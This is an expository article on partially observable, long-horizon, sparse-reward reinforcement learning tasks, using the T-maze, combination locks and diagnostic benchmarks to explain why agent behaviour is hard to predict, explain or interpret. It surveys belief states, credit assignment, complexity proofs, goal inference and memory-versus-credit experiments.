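# Partially observable, long-horizon, sparse-reward tasks as a testbed for understanding agent behaviour

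## Hidden information, long horizons and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The agent repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number, which is the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sequence of observations and actions in an episode is a trajectory. A language model can also serve as an agent if software called a harness passes it observations and carries out the actions it chooses.

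Researchers who want to understand how agents behave often study them in tasks where the agent sees only part of the world, has to act for hundreds or thousands of steps, and receives reward rarely or only at the end. The dungeon game NetHack and Minecraft both have all three properties. Such tasks are hard for the agent, and they also make it hard for an observer to predict what the agent will do next or explain its past actions.

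A maze small enough to work through by hand already shows most of the trouble. Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), placed an agent at one end of a corridor that leads to a T-junction. At the start, and only there, the agent sees a road sign that indicates which arm holds the goal. Every corridor cell looks like every other, and the junction looks the same whichever arm is correct. Suppose that ten corridor cells lie between the sign and the junction, and that the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the correct arm and nothing for anything else. (Bakker's own numbers were 4 for the correct arm and −0.1 for the wrong arm or for standing still.)

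### States, observations and the horizon

The standard model of a task with nothing hidden is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) and a reward function R(s, a). The transition function gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In the T-maze, a state combines the agent's position (start, one of ten corridor cells, or junction) with the side on which the reward lies, which makes 24 states before the agent enters an arm. The actions are steps north, south, east and west.

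The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent must choose actions or consider their consequences. In the maze, the direct route takes twelve steps, eleven to reach the junction and one to enter an arm. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the horizon. For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, which keeps the sum finite. When the horizon is finite, the best action generally depends on both the state and the number of steps left.

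A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent receives o but never s′. The T-maze has 24 states but only four observations: sign pointing left, sign pointing right, corridor and junction. Twenty of the states produce the observation "corridor".

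Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state of the world from the agent's internal state, which the agent updates after each observation and its policy uses to choose the next action. In an MDP, we can treat the two as the same, so an observer who can see the state of the world sees everything a good choice depends on. In a POMDP, the two states differ, and most of the difficulties below arise from this difference.

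An agent that carries no internal state between steps has to choose its action from the current observation alone. At the junction that observation is always the same, so the agent turns left with some fixed probability p. The reward is on the left half the time, so the agent succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever the value of p. If it sometimes fails to reach the junction, it does worse. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a little randomness often helps a memoryless policy, for instance by getting it out of loops. Randomizing the turn doesn't help here because p cancels, so the agent needs memory to succeed more than half the time.

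### What an ideal reasoner would believe

Remembering everything would be enough, but an ideal reasoner can compress the history into a belief state: a probability b(s) for each possible state of the world. After taking action a and observing o, it replaces b with b′ according to the formula that Kaelbling and colleagues give:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

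The sum is the probability, before considering the observation, that the world is now in state s′. For each state s the world might have been in, it multiplies the old belief b(s) by the chance T(s, a, s′) that the action led from s to s′. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights this prediction by how likely the observation would be in s′. Dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues call the result a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about the past would improve the agent's choices.

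Bakker's sign is always right, so a single look moves the belief from 0.5 to 1. If the sign were right only 80% of the time, seeing it point left would raise the belief in "left" from 0.5 to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80. A second, independent sign of the same accuracy that also pointed left would raise it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the second sign pointed right instead, the belief would return to 0.5. Seeing a corridor cell doesn't change the belief, because the observation "corridor" is equally likely whichever side holds the reward, so the factor O cancels.

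The second sign does not improve the agent's success rate. The two signs agree 68% of the time, and the agent is then right with probability 0.94. They disagree the other 32% of the time, when the agent has to guess and is right half the time. Its overall success rate is therefore 0.80, the same as with one sign. A third sign raises it to about 0.90.

A game whose rules the player must discover is also a POMDP. Suppose the signs are blue or green, and blue means left in some mazes and right in others, but nobody tells the agent which. We can add the rule to the state as another hidden component that never changes. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as the standard Bayesian treatment, in which the probabilities of the unknown quantities become part of the belief state. If the rule holds over several runs and both versions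 are equally likely beforehand, the agent's first turn is a guess about the side that also tests the rule.

The belief state describes what an ideal reasoner with a correct model of the task would believe. A trained network does not have to compute it, so experiments are needed to test whether a given network represents something similar.

### Rare reward and late reward

Reward is sparse when it is zero on almost every step, and delayed when it arrives long after the action that produced it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the literature often confuses the two, though each can occur without the other. An agent rewarded at every step for what it did ten steps earlier has delayed reward that is not sparse. A lock that gives a reward as soon as it opens, but opens for only one combination in ten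 thousand, has sparse reward with almost no delay. The T-maze has both, since reward comes at most once per episode and the sign the agent needs to get it lies eleven steps before the turn.

Sparse reward mainly makes exploration difficult, which means acting to learn about the task and not only to collect reward already known. With a limit of twelve steps, an agent that picks among the four actions at random must choose correctly every time, so it succeeds about once in 16.8 million episodes (4¹²). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows more generally that under uniform exploration, the shortfall from the best policy can grow exponentially with the horizon. Without the step limit, the random agent needs 288 steps on average to enter an arm, and the arm is correct half the time.

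Once the agent has a success in its records, it must work out which of about 288 actions caused the reward, a problem called credit assignment. In the maze, nearly all the actions were wandering. The turn mattered, but only in combination with the sign, and a random agent's successes provide little evidence of that. Bakker observed that the agent must first learn to walk reliably to the junction, because only then do its histories become short and regular enough for it to connect the sign with the turn. His recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from step to step as its memory, managed this in all ten training runs for corridors of up to 50 cells, but began to fail in longer ones.

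Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that failure in Bakker's maze could come from either memory or credit assignment, because the task demands both over the same stretch of time. They built two versions to separate the two. In the first, the agent sees the sign from its starting position, and a small penalty for each step of dawdling gives it immediate feedback on its movement, so the only long delay is between seeing the sign and using it. In the second, the sign is one step behind the start, so the agent must begin by walking away from the junction, and the benefit of doing so appears only at the end of the episode. Agents built on transformers, networks that read a long window of past inputs directly, solved the first version at lengths of up to 1,500 steps but failed the second at 250.

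Ni and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, since the agents had more memory than the task required and did reach the junction. That seems right, because exploration is unlikely to be the obstacle when a random first move finds the sign one time in four.

### Three things "understanding" can mean

Someone who claims to understand an agent's behaviour may mean that they can predict it, by giving good probabilities in advance for its next actions or the outcome of the episode. They may mean that they can explain it by identifying what made the difference, for example whether the agent would have turned the other way if the sign had. Or they may attribute goals and beliefs to the agent, and hold that a system with those goals and beliefs would act as the agent does, including in new situations. It is possible to succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. For example,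 a table of the agent's past turns for each sign can be used to predict its next turn very well without showing what its goal is.

An observer who starts watching when the agent is in the third corridor cell cannot predict which way it will turn. The agent steps east along the corridor whether it will turn left or right, and the difference exists only in its memory, so the observer gives each direction a probability of 0.5 until the turn itself. Seeing the sign helps if the agent uses it, but when evidence is less reliable, the observer also needs to know how much of it the agent requires before acting. Kaelbling and colleagues analyse an agent that listens at two doors for a tiger. If it hears correctly 85% of the time, the best policy is to wait until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. At 65%, the required lead is five.

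The observer also cannot work out the agent's path from its reward. If the reward does not depend on time, an agent that paces the corridor three times before turning earns exactly as much as one that walks straight to the junction. Pignatelli and colleagues use "breadth" for the number of different histories that produce the same outcome. When breadth is high, an observer can infer very little about the path from the reward. The uncertainty grows with the length of the route. If an observer has an independent 99% chance of being right about each step, they will get a whole twelve-step route right 89% of the time, but a thousand-step route almost never.

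The same three properties also make an agent's behaviour hard to explain. At the junction, the agent sees the same thing every time, so its current observation can't explain which way it turns. The cause is the sign it saw eleven steps earlier. In a task of several thousand steps, any of thousands of earlier observations could be the cause, alone or in combination, and each episode gives only one outcome to test these possibilities against. An agent that always turns left is right half the time, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Pignatelli and colleagues make a related point about training, that a success found by chance during exploration and one that came from accurate credit assignment can be the same behaviour, but only the second is likely to recur. An experimenter can resolve much of this quickly by rerunning the maze with the sign reversed, but an analyst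 who has only a log of old episodes may never be able to.

When an agent with memory outscores one without, the difference may not be due to memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in several simulated robot tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state outscored memoryless agents that saw all of it. The memoryless agents were missing no information, so something else about the networks or their training must explain the gap.

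Goals and beliefs are even harder to infer, because different combinations of them can explain the same action. With the 80% sign, an agent that does everything right still ends in the wrong arm in one episode out of five. An observer who knows where the reward is and sees the agent walk the other way can attribute the turn to a different goal or to a false belief. Kaelbling and colleagues also stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and that in general every action does some of each. In Ni and colleagues' maze with the sign behind the start, the best first move leads away from both arms, so anyone who infers the agent's goal from its direction of travel will infer the opposite of its actual goal.

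The corridor adds eleven steps in which an agent that seeks the reward, an agent that obeys the sign and an agent that merely heads east all do the same thing. Even what they do at the end may not distinguish the reward-seeker from the sign-follower. If the sign was right in every training episode, both policies always earned full reward, so training favoured neither. Telling them apart would require a maze where the sign is wrong and the agent can tell where the reward is by some other means.

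### A reward curve that stays at zero

Researchers usually track an agent's training with a curve of average reward per episode. When reward is sparse, this curve can stay at zero for a very long time, even if the agent has learned much of the task. In the T-maze with a twelve-step limit, for example, three very different agents all score zero or close to it. The first moves at random. The second walks straight to the junction and stops there. The third was trained in another maze, where the sign pointed to the empty arm, so it reads the sign, remembers it down the whole corridor, and turns the wrong way every time. The third agent would be perfect if it reversed its final turn, but its reward curve looks almost the same as the random agent's.

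How much an agent learns before its first reward also depends on how it is trained. If reward is the only training signal, the agent has probably learned little, because thousands of zeros give it no basis for preferring one action to another. But many agents also learn to predict their own observations or receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a language model brings knowledge from earlier training. Any of these agents could have an accurate map of the maze before earning any reward.

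Averaging over runs makes the curve even harder to read. In *A learning gap between neuroscience and reinforcement learning*, Wauthier, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2021) trained several algorithms on a maze where the agent must first go to a window to see which branch holds the reward. Individual runs typically either stayed at 0% success or jumped to about 50%, the level of guessing. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, averaged 10% over ten runs, although eight of them had failed and the other two were guessing. An agent that learned a model of its environment reached 50% after about 2,000 episodes and never rose above it. We can't tell from the score alone whether that agent never looked through the window or looked and then forgot what it saw. A record of where it went before choosing a branch would at least show whether it had looked.

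## What has been proved about planning, learning and inferring goals

Researchers have proved general versions of several difficulties that the T-maze illustrates. Some proofs concern planning, which means computing a good policy for a task whose rules the planner knows. Others concern learning, where the agent has to discover the rules by trial and error. A third group concerns inferring goals, where an observer sees what an agent does and tries to work out what it wants to achieve.

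### Planning with known rules

When the agent can observe the full state, a planner can work backwards from the last step. At that step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. At each earlier step, the best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward, which the planner has already computed. For the T-maze, this takes 24 states × 4 actions × 12 steps = 1,152 calculations, and doubling the horizon only doubles that number.

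When the state is hidden, the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen and done. A task with four observations and four actions can produce 4²³, or about 70 trillion, different histories by the twelfth decision, though the T-maze allows far fewer. A policy written as a table needs an entry for each possible history. This problem is known as the "curse of history", a term used in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022). Replacing the history with a belief state doesn't remove the problem, because each history can lead to a different belief.

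Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning with full observation is in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Planning with partial observation over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody has proved that such problems need exponential time, but most computer scientists expect that they do. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier. It is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, because the agent's plan is just a list of actions.

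Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, most likely, no agent can in general act optimally with modest memory and computation at each step, even after unlimited preparation. Golowich and colleagues cite later proofs that finding a policy merely close to optimal is also PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Restricting the agent to small policies helps somewhat, but even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*. These results matter for understanding an agent's behaviour because an observer who can't work out the best move can't easily tell whether an odd move was a mistake.

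Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with an infinite horizon (no limit on the number of steps), whether some policy achieves more than a given value. They adapted an undecidable problem about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. The problem is to decide whether such a machine accepts any string with a probability above some threshold. If each symbol is an action and the machine's state is hidden, then a string is a plan. When the task discounts later rewards, the exact comparison is still undecidable, but a planner can approximate the best value to any desired precision by ignoring rewards so distant that discounting has made them negligible.

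These proofs are about the hardest POMDPs, not typical ones. The T-maze is also a POMDP, and anyone can solve it by hand. Golowich and colleagues found that in the tasks behind the simpler of the 1987 hardness proofs, the agent gets no observations about the hidden state, which is hardly natural. They assumed instead that observations are always somewhat informative. If two beliefs about the hidden state differ by some amount, the distributions of observations they predict must differ by at least γ times that amount. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = ½.

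Golowich and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the effect of an agent's starting belief fades as it makes observations. If one agent starts with the correct belief about the state, another starts with no information about it, and both then see the same observations, the expected difference between their beliefs is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ after t steps, where S is the number of states. A policy that uses only a recent window of observations can therefore be nearly optimal, and a planner can find one in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

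The T-maze does not meet the condition. Its corridor cells carry no information about the side, so γ is zero, and the sign soon drops out of a short window of recent observations. Any task that requires the agent to remember a fact through a stretch of uninformative observations fails the condition for the same reason.

### Learning a combination lock

Learning can be impractical even when planning is trivial. Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens, giving a reward of 1, only after the right sequence of 20 presses. An agent that knows the sequence can open the lock without observing anything. But there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, and finding the right one by trial and error takes about 550 billion episodes on average, even if the agent never repeats a sequence. At a thousand episodes per second, that is more than 17 years.

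*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the lock as a POMDP. The hidden state is either good or bad. It starts good and stays good only as long as every press is correct. Both states produce the same observations until the end, so a failed episode rules out one sequence but doesn't show which press was wrong.

Now add a light that stays on as long as the state is good. The agent can try buttons at the first position until the light stays on, then repeat that press and work on the second position, and so on. It wastes at most three episodes per position, so it opens the lock within 61 episodes. The lock is just as long as before and the reward is just as rare and as late. But the agent has to use the light, by returning to the furthest point it has reached and trying something new there. If it presses buttons at random, it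 still needs about a trillion episodes. (Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration, is a lock with two actions and a visible position.)

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that no learning algorithm can always avoid the long search that the dark lock requires. For every algorithm there is a POMDP with K actions, horizon H and only 2H states on which it needs a number of episodes proportional to Kᴴ to find a near-optimal policy reliably. The transitions in these tasks are deterministic. The bound holds even if the agent only has to match the best memoryless policy, or if it starts with a list of candidate formulas for future reward that includes the correct one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues avoid the bound by assuming deterministic transitions and a correct formula that depends only on the current observation and action,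 but an agent in such a task doesn't need memory.

Suppose the light is unreliable, and is on 55% of the time when the state is good and 45% of the time when it is bad. An agent that tries a button 1,000 times will then classify it correctly with probability above 99.9%. There are 80 combinations of button and position, so the agent finds the whole sequence within 80,000 episodes with probability at least 90%. That is a lot for a 20-digit lock, but it is still about 14 million times fewer than the number of possible sequences.

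Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*. Their result uses the matrix of probabilities of each observation in each hidden state, with α as a lower bound on the matrix's smallest singular value. If α is above zero, different beliefs about the state always predict different frequencies of observations, and α measures how different. For the unreliable light, the smallest singular value is 0.1. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes that is polynomial in the horizon, in 1/α and in the numbers of states, actions and observations. They also showed that without the condition on α, the number of episodes needed is again exponential in the worst case. According to *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023), the best possible dependence on α is 1/α², so making the light half as informative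 can quadruple the number of episodes needed.

The condition can hold only if there are at least as many observations as states. Liu and colleagues relaxed this by letting the agent identify the state from a window of the next m observations. Their algorithm keeps every model of the task that explains the data almost as well as the best one does. For each episode, it picks the model with the highest predicted reward and follows the best policy for that model. The agent either gets that reward or learns that the model overestimated it. They also proved that the number of episodes must sometimes grow exponentially with the length of the window, as Aᵐ⁻¹, where A is the number of actions. In the T-maze, the window would have to reach back to the sign or forward to the reward, which takes six steps from the middle of the corridor. A longer corridor needs a longer window, so the guarantee is weakest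 for the tasks that require the most memory.

These guarantees bound the number of episodes but not the computing time. Before each episode, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues has to solve a planning problem at least as hard as the PSPACE-complete one. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) gives a method that avoids this by assuming observability in the sense of Golowich's planning result. Both the number of episodes and the computing time it needs are quasipolynomial.

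### Length, sparsity and the effective horizon

In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that length alone adds little difficulty when a task has a limited number of fully visible states. If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and 1, the number of episodes an agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles that logarithm. This is consistent with the lock getting harder with every extra press. The dark lock's state is hidden, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even the lock with a light gains new states with each extra press, while the theorem holds the number of states fixed.

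Similarly, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, explains that when a single final reward updates every action in a trajectory, the noise in the update depends on which trajectories occur and how the actions' contributions vary together. There is no general rule that the noise scales with length alone. The survey also cites a case in which language-model agents with sparse feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour, but treats it as one example of failure, not a law.

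In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2023) collected 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks, with complete tables of their states and transitions. This let them calculate exactly how hard each task should be under earlier theories. Those theories predicted deep RL's success poorly. Deep RL tended to succeed when the action that looks best if all later actions are random is also the optimal action, and this simpler property predicted success better than the earlier theories did.

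The effective horizon generalises this property. Suppose a search tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes the episode several times with random actions after each sequence, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead this search has to look to find the best action.

A very long task can have an effective horizon of one. Suppose an episode lasts a thousand steps and the only reward, at the very end, depends on the first action alone. The search can find the best action by trying each first action once. In the dark lock, random completions almost never succeed, so the search has to look all 20 steps ahead. Short tasks can also mislead the search. Suppose an agent can stay on a riverbank for a reward of 0.1 or cross a bridge for a reward of 1. Each of the bridge's five steps has one safe action out of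 four, and a fall gives a reward of −1. A random walker crosses once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the search prefers the riverbank until it considers all six actions together.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that bounds based on the effective horizon matched the performance of PPO and DQN better than earlier bounds did. DQN is an algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The effective horizon also predicted the effect of adding intermediate rewards or starting from a pre-trained exploration policy. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to tasks that involve chance.

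*The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) turned the group's measure into a benchmark of 43 environments. These have long effective horizons but few states, short episodes, deterministic transitions and shaped rewards, meaning extra rewards for progress along the way. PPO found an optimal policy in 8 of them and DQN in 12. Optimality is a strict standard, and because the group selected the environments for this kind of difficulty, the figures don't indicate how common it is. They do show that a task can be hard without long episodes or sparse rewards, so an agent's failure in a long game with rare rewards is weak evidence that length or rarity was the cause.

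### A door the agent walks past

An agent that walks past a door may not want what is behind it, or may not know what is there. Let v be how much the agent values the thing behind the door and p the probability it assigns to finding it there, and suppose the detour reduces its reward by 1. A rational agent takes the detour if pv is greater than 1, so an observer who sees it walk past learns only that pv is at most 1. An agent with p = 1 and v = 0.5 walks past, and so does an agent with p = 0.05 and v = 10, which values the thing twenty times as much.

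Knowing the agent's beliefs would not settle the question. If p is 1, any value of v below 1 fits. Ng and Russell (2000) made the general point about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything an agent does. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

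More experiments can narrow this down. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that an observer must know the optimal policy in several environments to fully determine the reward function. With the door, an experimenter could vary the length of the detour and note when the agent starts to take it. That measures pv. To separate p from v, the experimenter has to change one without the other, for instance by opening the door while the agent watches, so that it sees what is inside. If the agent still walks past, it presumably doesn't want the thing, provided that it noticed, understood and still remembers what it saw. In a task of several thousand steps, whether those conditions hold is a large part of what the observer wanted to find out.

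All of this assumes that the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that without this assumption, behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's goal. If a policy is optimal for some reward function R, the same behaviour could come from an agent that always chooses the worst possible action for the opposite reward, −R, or from one whose only goal is to follow that policy. These explanations agree on every action in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably help, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

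The argument for this ambiguity applies to any policy, unlike the hardness results for planning and learning, which are confined to contrived cases. In practice, observers infer goals by assuming that an agent is roughly competent, which is often sensible if training has made the agent good at the task. But an agent that is good at the task as a whole may still handle the door badly, so it could want the treasure, know where it is and walk past by mistake.

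### World models in agents that can reach many goals

The agent's behaviour at the door is much easier to interpret if the experimenter sets the goal. Suppose we instruct a competent agent to fetch the treasure, which sets v to 10. If it walks past the door, p is at most 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that uses this kind of inference to derive a model of the environment from a policy and its goals. By comparison, planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model.

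The theorem applies to an agent that accepts a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent must choose its actions without randomness. The environment must be fully visible, with finitely many states that are all reachable from one another and rules that do not change. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about the agent's training or internal structure.

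The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes and then closes again, and an experimenter who can't see the door wants to find this number from the agent's choices alone. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then get at most k openings in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then get more than k. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters, and an optimal agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. The experimenter repeats the question for each k. The agent presses blue for small k and switches to red at k = 70. Dividing 70 by 100 gives the probability.

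An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different k, which is why the estimate has an error. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with 100 sub-goals and 0.02 for goals with 1,000. An agent that reaches long chains of goals must therefore have learned the environment's transitions accurately, even if nobody built a model into it. It can still know little about rare events, because the permitted error may be larger than P when P is very small. If the agent is only good at single-step goals, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

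The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. An agent trained to maximise its score in NetHack does not take goals as input, so we cannot offer it bets. Richens and colleagues point to recent agents that can follow goals written in formal logic. They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agent learned to reach longer goals, at about the rate given by the formula. This result is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

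A model recovered in this way shows what information the policy contains but, as Richens and colleagues note, not whether the agent uses that information to plan. If an agent knows its environment well but plans badly, the procedure can miss some of what it knows. Probes that read the network's internal activity may find that knowledge.

The theorem also leaves out hidden states. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that see only part of the state and choose partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the bets concern the true state of the world. The agent has to know the odds to choose the right button, but it can then act at random and win without finding out that it has won. If the goals concern what the agent observes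 instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an experimenter could still recover. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time to act, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

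## Small environments that isolate one difficulty

When an agent fails in a large game, it may have forgotten something, never found the reward, or found it without working out which actions led to it. The score can be the same in all three cases. Researchers therefore build small environments where they can vary one property and hold the rest fixed. The property might be how long the agent must remember a fact, how many steps separate an action from its reward, or how much of the world is visible. If the agent succeeds at one setting and fails at the next, the property that changed is the only candidate cause.

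Varying only one property of an environment is difficult. For example, lengthening the corridor in Bakker's T-maze makes memory, exploration and credit assignment harder at once.

The tests in bsuite, a collection of diagnostic tasks that Osband and colleagues published in 2020, isolate difficulties more cleanly. In Memory Length, the agent sees a cue on the first step and has to act on it on the last. Its actions in between don't matter, so lengthening the task strains only memory. In Umbrella Length, the agent decides on the first step whether to take an umbrella and finds out on the last step whether it needed one. It can always see whether it has the umbrella, so it has nothing to remember, and lengthening the task strains only credit assignment. Deep Sea, the two-action version of the combination lock, tests exploration. The agent moves down a square grid one row per step and finds the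 treasure only if it chooses correctly in every row.

### How much memory a task needs

Ni and colleagues turned "memory" and "credit assignment" into two lengths that can be compared across tasks. The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent steps that its choice of action depends on. For credit assignment, let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected reward over the next n steps if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows its policy. The credit assignment length is the smallest n at which the best action a* is ahead of every worse action:

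$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a') \text{ for every worse action } a'\,\}$$

The credit assignment length of a whole task is the largest c(h) that an optimal policy encounters. If several policies are optimal, Ni and colleagues use the one for which this maximum is smallest. They give both the memory length and the credit assignment length of Bakker's maze as T, the length of the episode. In the maze they built to test memory alone, a penalty for delay of 1/(T − 1) per step reduces the credit assignment length to 1 and leaves the memory length at T.

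Ni and colleagues estimated both lengths by hand for more than two dozen existing tasks. The table below lists several of these and two other common tests. MiniGrid is a family of grid worlds in which the agent sees only the squares in front of it. The CT-graph, or configurable tree graph, is a branching maze in which the experimenter sets the number of forks, the branches at each fork and the waiting time between forks. In Memory Maze, the agent explores a three-dimensional maze and must repeatedly find the object whose colour it is given. Memory Gym includes Mortar Mayhem, where the agent watches a list of movement commands and then carries them out.

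*POPGym* (2023) offers 15 environments, each with at least three difficulty levels, and 13 memory networks to compare. Its observations are small sets of numbers instead of images, so many of the networks train in under two hours on one consumer graphics card.

| Task | What is hidden | Longest episode | When reward comes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bsuite: Deep Sea | Nothing | One step per row | At one corner, after small costs on the way | Exploration |
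| bsuite: Memory Length | The cue, after the first step | 100 steps | On the last step | Memory |
| bsuite: Umbrella Length | Nothing the agent needs | 100 steps | On the last step, after random rewards | Credit assignment |
| MiniGrid: key and door | Squares outside the agent's view | 640 steps in an 8 × 8 grid | On reaching the goal behind the door | Exploration through several sub-tasks |
| MiniGrid: Memory | An object seen earlier | 1,445 steps in a 17 × 17 grid | On choosing the matching object | Memory, over at most 51 steps |
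| CT-graph | The agent's position, where places look alike | Set by the forks and waiting times | At one endpoint | Exploration with an adjustable delay |
| Memory Maze, 15 × 15 | Walls and objects out of sight | 4,000 steps | On reaching each requested object | Memory for places |
| Memory Gym: Mortar Mayhem | The commands, once shown | 135 steps | After each command carried out correctly | Memory for a sequence |
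| POPGym: Autoencode | The cards, once shown | 311 steps | For each card repeated in reverse order | Memory for a sequence |
| POPGym: Repeat First | The first card | 831 steps | For each correct answer | Memory, in intention |

A task can require much less memory than the length of its episodes suggests. MiniGrid's memory task allows 1,445 steps, but an optimal agent never has to look back more than 51, which is three times the side of the maze. In Repeat First, the agent has to keep naming the first card it saw, for up to 831 steps. Ni and colleagues put the necessary memory at two steps, presumably because an agent that named the right card last time can copy its own last action. Such an agent would appear to remember the first card, but if it named the wrong card once, it would keep naming that card for the rest of the episode.

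### Transformers and recurrent networks

Ni and colleagues built their two mazes to find out why transformers do well in RL. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of recurrent network that Bakker used. Both kinds of network had hidden states of the same size and were trained with the same variant of DQN, and the transformer's window covered the whole episode. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

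In the maze with the sign visible from the start, transformers solved the task at up to 1,500 steps, but LSTMs began to fail at 250. At that length, the LSTMs earned less than the 0.5 that an agent without memory can get by guessing at the junction. This suggests that they were also losing reward along the corridor, so forgetting the sign was probably not their only problem.

With the sign behind the start, both LSTMs and transformers failed at 250 steps. Transformers did better than LSTMs at lengths of around 100, and extra layers helped up to about that length. But no transformer solved the longer mazes, and four layers did no better than two.

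Ni and colleagues then repeated the comparison with images. In Key-to-Door, the agent has to pick up a key, spend a long phase collecting apples, and then use the key to open a door. The reward for taking the key comes only at the end, and both LSTMs and transformers rarely succeeded at 250 steps. In Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples, and then has to choose the square of that colour from among three. This is a memory task like the first maze, but the transformers' advantage nearly disappeared. They collected many more apples than the LSTMs but chose the right square only slightly more often, at close to the one-in-three rate of guessing.

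Ni and colleagues' explanation is that a longer middle phase means more apples, so the final choice makes up a smaller share of the total reward and the agent has less reason to learn it. The transformers remembered a sign for 1,500 steps when half their reward depended on it, but barely learned to remember a colour when most of their reward came from apples. A low score on a memory task is therefore weak evidence that a network can't remember.

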